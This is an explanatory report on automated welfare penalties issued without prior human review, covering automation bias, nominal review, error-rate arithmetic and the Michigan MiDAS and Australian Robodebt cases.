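# Automatic penalties without prior human review: what cases, experiments and field studies show about automation bias and human checks

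## How a flag becomes a penalty, and where a person can check it

An automatic penalty is a fine, debt, suspension of payments, wage deduction or account closure that results from a computer's output without a person judging the case. Many of the best-known examples come from welfare agencies, which use software to look for people who claimed benefits they weren't entitled to. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes such schemes in Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia, where agencies wrongly pursued thousands of people.

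The agencies do have fraud to find. Gilman cites a US government estimate that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion from unemployment insurance during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of everything the programme paid out. She blames organised crime, rather than ordinary claimants, for most of today's benefit fraud. No agency has the staff to compare every claim with every payroll record by hand. Software can do this cheaply, and the cheapest next step is to have it send the bills as well.

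The penalty can then take effect before anyone looks at the case, or someone can look at the case and still follow the software. These two failures need separate evidence.

### From data match to collection

Most schemes start with a data match or a score. In a data match, software compares two sets of records about the same person, such as benefit claims and employers' wage reports, and picks out conflicts. A score is an estimate of how likely a claim is to be wrong. Both produce a flag, which is a mark against a person or case before anyone has made a decision.

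A flag is often weaker evidence than it looks. For example, a woman may work until the middle of a quarter, lose her job and claim unemployment benefit for the remaining weeks. Her employer reports one wage total for the quarter. Software that compares this total with her claim flags the claim because she had wages and benefits in the same three months, though she never drew both in the same week. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, a set of answers to questions from state agencies, rules out finding an overpayment on a quarterly total alone, because the state does not know what the person earned in any given week.

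The steps after a flag vary from scheme to scheme. US unemployment insurance is a good guide because the federal government set out the steps in *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015), a U.S. Department of Labor letter to state agencies that has no expiry date. A state that gets a "hit" from a data match must verify it independently, for example with information from the employer or the claimant, and cannot rely on a second database to do so. The state must also notify the person of the problem and give them a chance to answer, within 30 days or another period set by state law (the Department accepts seven days).

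The state may issue a finding only after that. A finding is the official decision that the person owes money or committed fraud, and it must be in writing and include the facts, the legal basis, the possible penalties and how to appeal. The state keeps paying the benefit until it issues the finding. In the Department's own example, a state that gets a hit on a Tuesday has until the Friday of the following week to decide, and must pay if it hasn't decided by then.

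The penalty follows the finding, and then the agency collects the debt. It may hold back part of the person's current benefit or use garnishment, taking the debt directly from wages, a tax refund or a bank account. Appeal is the last step, but the U.S. Department of Labor lets states start deducting before the time to appeal has run out, unless state law forbids it or a request to waive the debt is pending.

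The Department requires staff to make any finding of fraud, because fraud depends on credibility and intent. For an ordinary overpayment, software can issue the finding without further staff action if the state made a reasonable attempt to reach the claimant, the claimant did not reply, and the employer's information is enough to establish the existence and amount of the debt for a given week. A claimant who does not reply can therefore end up owing a debt with no person involved. Practice can also depart from these rules. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan issued fraud findings and garnished wages with no human check.

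### Four arrangements

A scheme can run from flag to collection with no person involved, or it can include prior human review, in which a person examines the case and can change the outcome before the penalty takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes this stage as the critical window in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because a person can still step in before the output does any harm. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds a usable test, which is whether the reviewer can override, suspend or disregard the output.

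Many reviews are only nominal, meaning that a person formally approves the flag but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to reject it. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) borrowed the term "rubber stamp" for this from other scholars and noted that officials may also follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

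From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three categories. The software allocated support and did not impose penalties. Advisers had formal authority to change any classification, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

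In the fourth arrangement, after-the-fact review, a person examines the case only once the penalty has taken effect, usually because the affected person appealed. This review is often available in addition to one of the other arrangements. US states must offer a hearing to anyone whose claim they deny, so "no human check" in an American benefit scheme normally means that a person checks the case only if the claimant asks.

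Prior review and nominal review can look identical from the outside, which matters for policy because many rules require only that a human take part. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for such oversight. He concluded that most research finds people cannot oversee algorithms reliably, and that requiring them to do so gives agencies a false sense of security about faulty tools. His documents cover much more than penalties (ten concern risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare), so his conclusion is a reason to look closely at reviewers in penalty schemes but does not establish how reliable they are.

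### Why the order matters

Even if a caseworker spends the same hour on the same file, it matters whether the review comes before the penalty or after an appeal. In a review before the penalty, the agency has to gather the evidence and can't impose the penalty if there is a gap. Once the penalty is in place, the person has to receive the notice, understand it, meet the deadline and perhaps find payslips from years ago, and the penalty stands if evidence is still missing. Gilman lists this shift in the burden of proof among the faults the failed schemes shared.

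No one reviews the cases of people who miss the notice or the deadline to appeal, so most errors can remain even if every appeal is decided correctly. In Michigan, according to a federal appeals court that Gilman quotes, "the vast majority" of the accused learned of the finding only after the time to appeal had run out.

The other difference is money. *Workers Denied* (2025), by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, notes that when a state wrongly refuses people unemployment benefit, even those who win on appeal have to find the rent in the meantime. A wage deduction would probably cause similar harm, and the person may also have planned around money already in hand.

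There is a case for acting before review in some situations, because review takes staff time and the agency may keep paying someone who is cheating until it is finished. The U.S. Department of Labor accepts that a state may correct an obvious administrative error, such as loading a week's benefit onto a debit card twice, before telling the claimant, provided it explains the error afterwards and offers an appeal. That seems reasonable where the facts require no judgment, but deciding whether a claimant worked in a particular week, or lied about it, does require judgment.

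### Automation bias

A reviewer with enough time and full authority may still approve a wrong flag. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to miss a problem the system missed, even when evidence that it is wrong is available. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied pilots of highly automated aircraft who let the computer's cues replace their own search for information.

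*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

In a benefits office, a caseworker makes a commission error by approving a debt even though a payslip in the file disproves it. An omission error might be failing to open a fraudulent claim because the software passed it. Omission errors can also hurt honest claimants. If the software doesn't flag conflicting income records, a caseworker who trusts it to do so will treat the file as routine.

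*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of automation bias in work with AI tools, including medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of the bias appeared to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. A rate measured in a cockpit is therefore weak evidence of the rate in a benefits office, and the same caution applies to controlled experiments on wrong advice.

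Automation bias and nominal review are also different problems with different remedies. For example, training in critical thinking would not have helped a Polish adviser whose manager prohibited overrides.

### A worked example

How much a reviewer has to correct depends on how many flags are wrong, and most can be wrong even when the software's error rates look low. In a hypothetical agency with 100,000 claimants, 2,000 (2 percent) are ineligible. The agency's software flags 90 percent of the ineligible claimants and 5 percent of the eligible ones. That produces 1,800 correct flags and 4,900 wrong ones, so 73 percent of the flagged claimants are eligible. This share is called the false discovery rate.

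Eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many more wrong flags than right ones. If 10 percent of claimants were ineligible, the same software would produce 9,000 right flags and 4,500 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of 33 percent. Estimating what share of flags will be wrong therefore requires the share of ineligible people in the population as well as the vendor's accuracy figures.

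In this example, if a reviewer cleared half of the wrong flags and none of the right ones, 2,450 of the 4,250 people penalized, or 58 percent, would still be innocent. To lower that share to 10 percent, the reviewer would have to clear about 4,700 of the 4,900 wrong flags. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, would then be about 70 percent. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases would also miss the 200 ineligible claimants whom the software did not flag.

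Reports often confuse the false discovery rate with other measures. To set them side by side, suppose that every flag becomes a penalty, that a tenth of the wrongly penalised appeal and all win, and that a twentieth of the rightly penalised appeal and all lose. (The appeal rates are invented.)

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 4,900 of 6,700 flags | 73% |
| Share of eligible claimants wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 4,900 of 98,000 | 5% |
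| Share of all claimants wrongly flagged | 4,900 of 100,000 | 4.9% |
| Share of appeals won | 490 of 580 appeals | 84% |
| Appeals won, as a share of all penalties | 490 of 6,700 penalties | 7% |

An agency could truthfully announce that appeals overturn only 7 percent of its penalties, and its critics could truthfully reply that 84 percent of appeals succeed. Neither figure measures the share of all penalties that are wrong, which in this case is 73 percent.

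Published reversal rates also vary widely depending on what they are a percentage of. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Reversal Rates* counts reversals as a percentage of cases heard, which leaves out everyone who did not appeal. Parking fines show how much this matters, although they are not automated benefit decisions and only the arithmetic carries over. The Highland Council's *Penalty Charge Notices (PCNs) issued* (2026) covers the Scottish authority's fines since July 2018. Motorists had won 126 of 198 formal appeals, or 64 percent, including those the council did not contest, but these wins were about 0.1 percent of all notices. The Devon County Council's *Overturned Penalty Charge Notices (PCNs)* lists 3,307 successful informal challenges for 2024–25, about 39 percent of those decided and 5 percent of all notices. Neither dataset shows how many unchallenged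 fines were wrong.

The appeals court that Gilman quotes on Michigan mixed up the terms when it used "false-positives" for the 93 percent of reviewed fraud findings that did not involve fraud. That figure is the false discovery rate among the reviewed cases. A false positive rate of 93 percent would mean that the state had accused nearly all its honest claimants. An error rate also needs a definition of "wrong," because a person can owe money without having committed fraud. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), officials gave the absence of any overpayment as the reason for only 5 percent of reversals.

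### What each kind of evidence can show

Case reports, which rest on court files, audits and journalism, give the fullest picture of what happens to people when nobody checks. But they are poor at isolating the effect of the missing check, because failed schemes tend to have several faults at once. For example, Michigan's software also worked from incomplete data and posted its questions to online accounts that many people no longer used. An audited comparison comes closer to isolating the effect, because British officials ran one scheme for suspending Child Benefit in several ways between 2024 and 2026. The order of the steps changed while the benefit stayed the same, though other things may have changed too.

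Experiments are well suited to testing how wrong advice affects reviewers, because the researcher knows the right answer and decides who sees the wrong advice. A difference in errors between groups therefore has a clear cause. But volunteers have no backlog and no manager counting the cases they close. Field studies observe officials who have both, though the right answer is often unknown. A low override rate may then mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers approve whatever it produces.

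## Michigan: fraud findings and wage garnishment with no human check

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software decide tens of thousands of fraud cases and start collecting the penalties. The agency had ordered the software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), when the state was short of money. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's Auditor General thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. According to Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the agency also hoped to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. Soon after the launch, the number of people it suspected of fraud rose fivefold.

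### From wage record to garnishment

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, gives the fullest account of how MiDAS worked. The judge called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." It ran on logic trees, which are fixed if-then rules, that the agency itself had written.

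The software compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had said about their eligibility. It also searched old claims, the earliest from 2007 according to the Detroit Free Press' *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (2017). If an employer reported wages as a quarterly total, MiDAS divided it evenly over the weeks of the quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Khadija Cole, one of the five, received a notice that listed her wages as $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency demanded $362 back for each of those 13 weeks, or $4,706, and added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824.

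A discrepancy triggered a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence got it in an online account, with an email telling them to look there. They had 10 days to answer, while those who used paper had 14. Many claimants had stopped drawing benefits long before and had little reason to check the account. In an earlier opinion from the same court, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), the judge recorded the claimants' allegation that some questionnaires were never sent.

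The form gave no facts about the suspected fraud and no warning that silence would count as guilt. If the claimant missed the deadline, the logic tree produced a finding that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the claimant denied any intent. MiDAS had no programming to assess intent. The Auditor General criticised the questions in April 2016. According to the account of the audit in the Detroit Free Press' *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency* (2016), claimants could be found to have committed fraud for answering that they had applied for benefits because they needed the money.

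MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. It then generated two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and a bill for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. The claimant had 30 days to appeal, after which the software sent a demand for payment. If the claimant did not pay, it sent the state and federal tax authorities a request for any refund. If the refund did not cover the debt, the agency garnished the claimant's wages. No step in the court's account required a judge's approval, and a judge heard the case only if the claimant appealed. According to the 2018 opinion, the agency's letters listed wage garnishment separately from court collection.

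Staff did work on the garnishments. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), the district judge described a collections unit that checked whether debtors had fallen behind, sent warning letters and could agree payment plans. But the unit had no say in whether a person owed the money, and its head testified that she had no power to stop a collection. When debtors called to dispute the finding, her staff told them to hang up and call a different number.

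Kristen Mendyk's case shows that the agency could take a person's money without having reached them. It sent its questionnaire and findings to an address she had left, and between 2014 and 2016 the post office returned several of its letters. In the same years the agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. However, she had a duty to keep her address current, and she conceded that she had misreported her wages, though she said this was a mistake. She admitted fraud in a later settlement with the agency. A caseworker who spoke to her before the penalty might have reached the same finding, but would have heard her explanation first.

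### Missing documents and early warnings

Some findings were wrong because MiDAS could not read evidence the agency already held. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, collected examples from appeal rulings. Nathan Gazza had faxed in his form, but the agency scanned faxes into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read, so the software treated him as if he had sent nothing. Robert Kester had correctly reported that he quit his job, and the agency had denied him benefits for that reason. MiDAS still found that he had committed fraud, apparently because his report was lost in the move from the old mainframe.

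Judges were throwing out such cases by April 2014, 16 months before the agency stopped the automated findings. The lawyer who later ran the agency's policy unit testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his recommendations "went unheeded." The director told the court that she turned off the automated findings around August 2015 because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. She still disputed the U.S. Department of Labor's view that federal rules forbade automated findings.

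Money may help to explain the delay. According to federal officials cited in WDET's *Levin* (2016), the agency penalised nearly 30,000 people a total of $57 million in 2014 and 2015. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, the agency's spokesman blamed the errors on employers sending inaccurate information. That may account for some cases, but the agency's own rule spread a quarterly total over every week.

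### What the published error figures count

Reported error rates for MiDAS range from 44 to 93 percent, and most of them can be correct at once because they cover different cases.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 93% | Findings reversed among the 22,427 automated ones that the agency reviewed first, in 2016 |
| 85% | Findings reversed among 40,195 that software alone had issued and nobody had appealed |
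| 44% | Findings reversed among 22,589 that software had started, an investigator had then handled, and nobody had appealed |
| 70% | Findings reversed among all 62,784 that nobody had appealed |
| 8% | Fraud findings that judges upheld, among those that claimants appealed |
| About 40,000 | People whose cases the agency was reviewing in early 2017 |

The best-known figure is the 93 percent of reviewed fraud findings that involved no fraud. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying count as 20,965 of 22,427. The agency carried out this review with the U.S. Department of Labor, although the claimants' complaint attributes it to the Auditor General.

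The rates of 85 and 44 percent come from a larger review, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017). If all 22,427 cases from the first review are among the 40,195 automated ones, the agency must have reversed about 74 percent of the rest, which would bring the average down from 93 to 85 percent.

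So the 93 percent figure overstates the error rate for the scheme as a whole. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies it to all of the more than 60,000 findings, which would make about 56,000 of them wrong, but the agency reversed 43,928. Six years later, the agency's director was still using the 93 percent figure, telling the Auditor General that the old system had "a 93% error rate in making false fraud findings" (Dale, 2023).

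The 8 percent comes from the Auditor General's audit of February 2016, as reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92 percent includes cases that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so it is not the share of appealed findings that were false. Judges also upheld the agency in only 21 percent of appeals unrelated to fraud. Some of the agency's losses may reflect poor preparation. One claimant told WDET that nobody from the agency came to her hearing.

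Appeals reached few of the errors. Claimants resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7 percent, by appealing. The rest would have stood if the agency had not reopened them under pressure from the federal government, a congressman and the courts.

The number of people wrongly accused is less certain. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) gives a figure of about 40,000 residents, but this includes everyone whose case was under review, even people whose fraud the agency later confirmed. Six months later, the agency counted 49,910 people in the completed review. They averaged about 1.26 findings each, so 43,928 reversals would correspond to roughly 35,000 people. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) puts the number of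 people receiving refunds at nearly 40,000. A fair estimate therefore seems to be 35,000 to 40,000 wrongly accused people.

The agency stated in August 2017 that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. These people did not owe a fourfold penalty. Some of those accused also faced prosecution, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017 (Associated Press, 2017).

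### Did the investigators help?

The 85 and 44 percent error rates are the closest thing in the Michigan case to a test of human review. They seem to suggest that involving a person halved the error rate but still left it very high. The evidence that the rate stayed high is fairly solid, because 44 percent of 22,589 is about 9,900 wrong findings in cases that a member of staff had handled, but the evidence that involving a person halved the rate is much weaker.

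The review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so the 22,589 cases exclude any flag that an investigator checked and cleared. The 44 percent is therefore the error rate among the cases that remained after any staff review. It can't be converted into an override rate without data on the flags staff started with.

The 44 percent error rate could reflect excellent checking or none, depending on how many of the flags that investigators received were wrong. If they received the same mix as the software decided alone, with 85 percent wrong, and upheld every correct flag, they must have dismissed about 86 percent of the wrong ones. If only 44 percent of their flags were wrong to begin with, they could have upheld every flag and produced the same figure.

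The optimistic version is hard to believe because investigators would have had to examine about 84,000 flags and clear about 62,000 of them while the agency was trying to cut a third of its staff. More likely, the cases that reached an investigator differed from the start.

In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), officials said the staff-handled cases also involved contact with the claimant. Many of the automated findings were defaults against people who had never replied. Part of the gap may therefore come from hearing the claimant's side rather than from an investigator's judgment, and a better questionnaire might also have achieved that. People who had been in contact with the agency were probably also more likely to know about the finding and appeal it, and the comparison excluded appealed cases.

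The agency's sorting of cases by staff involvement is also doubtful. Between May and August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's count of cases with some staff involvement fell from about 28,000 to 22,589, while its total rose from roughly 50,000 to 62,784. Neither release explains the change. In the Cahoo case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk. But her file marks each stage of the decision "batch," meaning an automatic step, and the stages followed one another within seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The judge found it curious that the witness had not addressed this. A staff member had opened Mendyk's cases, and "involvement" may have meant only that in some of the others.

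When staff made the finding, they used the same logic trees as the software. Michelle Davison's file has employees' names beside every step but one. They had sent the questionnaire to an address in Flint where, by her account, she no longer lived. She gave the agency a new address that December, but nobody resent the questionnaire, and in January 2015 the agency issued another fraud finding against her. She learned of it when the tax authorities took her refund, appealed late and won in 2017. Her case fits nominal review better than automation bias. The rule required a fraud finding when a claimant did not answer, so an attentive employee who followed it would have reached the same result.

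The agency's reasons for reversing staff-handled cases support the same conclusion. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 72 percent of the reversals, the original finding was based on wages averaged over a quarter, a method that the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. All other reasons account for about 1,900 reversals, or 13 percent of the cases reviewed. Most of the errors that got past staff therefore came from agency policy rather than from staff missing something in the file.

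Some of those reversals may have let off people who had committed fraud, because the agency reversed averaged cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. But 15 percent of the reversals followed a conversation with the claimant that produced new information, which is some evidence that contacting claimants before penalizing them would have prevented errors.

CSG Government Solutions, the agency's consultant, had proposed a different design, in which MiDAS would only recommend a decision and an examiner would review it before any penalty. But the process would have favored agreeing with the software. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, and the proposal mentions no such step for one who agreed. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the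 penalty too harsh. That reluctance was probably a useful safeguard, given that the penalty was fourfold.

### Lawsuits, refunds and a replacement

In February 2017 the agency settled *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal suit that sought changes to its practices but no damages. It agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, to obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and to wait for pending appeals before collecting. According to the Detroit Free Press, the settlement also ended garnishments and tax seizures for people with findings from the MiDAS period. The state legislature had already passed *House Bill No. 4982* (2016), which requires additional notice and examination before a fraud finding. Kohl reports that legislators later cut the maximum penalty from 400 to 100 percent of the overpayment.

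Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman had sued the agency in state court in 2015 on behalf of everyone in his position. The state argued that he had no claim because it had already refunded his money, and in July 2017 an appeals court dismissed the case as filed too late. The plaintiffs appealed to the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022, and in January 2024 the Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, fewer than one in ten of those wrongly accused. The settlement averaged about $6,700 per person before any legal fees and was in addition to the $20.8 million in refunds the agency had announced in 2017.

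The Cahoo plaintiffs, who sued officials and contractors in federal court, did less well. In 2019 a federal appeals court let them proceed with their claim that MiDAS had cut off benefits and seized money without notice or a hearing. By the time the same court decided *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* in June 2023, the trial judge had refused to let them represent a class, and four plaintiffs remained. None of the four had lost benefits they were already receiving. The agency had sent each one notices, with a right to appeal, months or years before it took any money. The appeals court held that no clearly established law forbade this and granted the two remaining officials immunity, without deciding whether the notices were constitutional. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

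In January 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *Audit of Unemployment Claims Processing Ignores Context, Reforms* a halt to collections on claims made since March 2020 while protests and appeals were pending. The agency had promised in 2017 to wait for appeals, so the announcement suggests that it had not kept that promise for these claims. Kohl reported in 2024 that the agency was still garnishing some people over MiDAS-era findings that they had not appealed in time.

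MiDAS stayed in use after August 2015, with staff making the fraud findings. The agency later hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a $78 million replacement. According to Carr, the agency planned to have it working by 2025.

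## Australia: welfare debts raised by income averaging

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's federal government used averaged wages, as Michigan did, to claim money back from people who had received benefits. It often averaged wages over a year rather than a quarter. The scheme, known as Robodebt, had no proper basis in law. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

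The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, gives the fullest account and made 57 recommendations. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview of how the scheme worked and continued for four years.

### From tax record to debt collector

For years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared tax and benefit records. If an employer had reported more pay than the recipient had declared, the department treated the discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Its officers investigated about 20,000 cases a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Before raising any debt, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay information.

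In May 2015 the government adopted a package of measures that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching records on a much larger scale. The department had counted 866,857 discrepancies in three past financial years. At 20,000 files a year, its officers would have needed 43 years to review them all, so the savings depended on removing officers from the process. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases officers used to review in a year.

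The extra flags were also less promising, because officers had already reviewed the most promising files from each of those years. The Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably found most of the money owed.

The department's letter directed the recipient to a website to confirm or correct an employer's name, a pay total and a period of work. It included the words "You need to tell us," although the department had not invoked any legal power to demand an answer. Officials left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online. The pay could be five years old, but the department's website advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed, and others were unhelpful.

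If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the discrepancy, or agreed with the pay total, the software divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period. Some people confirmed the total online because it was correct for the year, and nobody warned them that confirming it would lead to a debt. Others never saw the letter, because the department had written to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

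The department could add a 10 percent penalty, which it called a "recovery fee." A penalty required proof that the person had failed to report income, but officials seem to have assumed that an averaged debt was proof enough. The department then deducted repayments from the benefits of people still receiving them and required everyone else to agree to a repayment plan. It used debt collectors to pursue people who did not respond and could seize their tax refunds. Beach notes that it also recovered money from bank accounts. Many people first heard of the debt from a collector, and the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated it.

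### How averaging creates a debt

A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year. Her employer reports to the tax office that she earned $26,000 over the whole year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight. Because she truthfully declared no earnings while on benefits, she appears to have hidden $13,000.

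The size of the debt depends on how fast the benefit falls as income rises. Suppose that the benefit is $600 a fortnight, that recipients can earn $200 before losing any of it, and that they then lose 50 cents for each further dollar. (These rates are invented.)

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $600 |
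| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $200 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $400 |

The supposed overpayment comes to $5,200 over 13 fortnights, and the penalty raises the bill to $5,720, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings in the first half of the year, but this doesn't help her because she claimed no benefit then.

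Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had given exact dates, because the software used the period the employer stated. But employers only had to state the financial year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. More generally, the earnings of people who need benefits for part of a year have usually changed during that year.

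The software also had faults unrelated to averaging. It sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

### An unlawful rule and a missing officer

Australia's Social Security Act based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. Ministers were briefed in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal on its way to Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and included a statement that no legislation was necessary.

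The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, during his 2017 inquiry into Robodebt. The commission cleared the four other people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

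The rule would have been unlawful even if an officer had applied it. The lack of review by an officer was a separate fault, because software can also make mistakes when it applies a lawful rule. In the example, an officer following the old procedure would have asked the employer for pay details and learned that the woman had stopped work halfway through the year.

The Royal Commission described the removal of "the human element" as a key factor in the harm and found that the department had issued debts based on incorrect data without review, according to passages quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. The Commission also called the system "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

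### Would a reviewer have helped?

A reviewer told to apply averaging would probably have made little difference. The department ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. Even an attentive officer following that instruction would have billed the woman in the example for the same $5,200, so the review would have been nominal, as in Michigan.

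Adding staff later did not fix the scheme either. The online system worked so badly that the department hired many temporary staff to handle enquiries. But figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show that about 929,000 of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews, or 81 percent, belonged to the phases that began in 2017 and 2018. This is weaker evidence than the manual version provides, because answering enquiries is different from deciding whether someone owes money.

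The reviewers who rejected averaging worked outside the department, at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members set debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. They could reject the rule as well as the calculation. But they saw only the cases of people who had managed to understand the debt and appeal, and each ruling settled only one case. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The department recalculated the debts in those cases as directed, did not appeal the rulings, and went on averaging everyone else's income.

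Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that automation bias and a general discomfort with uncertainty may explain why many people recognised the flaws but did not challenge the system's output. That may be true of some staff, but it does not explain senior officials' conduct very well. They had legal warnings in 2014, in August 2018 in a draft opinion from outside solicitors, and in March 2019 from government lawyers. They seem to have been defending a policy and its expected savings rather than trusting the system's output.

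Requiring officers to obtain pay records, as they once had to, would have helped a great deal. But the department would then have had to drop most of the 866,857 reviews or hire enough people to do them properly, and the budgeted savings were based on it doing neither.

### Refunds, settlements and harm

Soon after the full launch, in December 2016 and January 2017, the press reported many demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, also wrote to the minister about averaging and the penalty. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 then made the scheme easier to defend by concluding that its rules reflected the law. Officials had given the Ombudsman a misleading account of the 2014 legal advice before he reached that conclusion.

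Two court cases eventually forced a change. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying solely on averaging that November, and in 2020 it promised to refund or cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The Royal Commission put the refunds at $746 million.

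Some of the 433,000 people who received unlawful demands did owe money. The class action includes a category for people whose debts, once recalculated without averaging, were at least as large as the amount the government had taken from them. The refunds covered averaged debts whether or not the person owed money, so they do not show the false discovery rate. The Royal Commission could not establish how many debts turned out to be too small to be worth collecting once payslips were available.

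A 2021 settlement paid about $112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared, and two members of the class action sought to reopen the case. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, with $475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily (2026).

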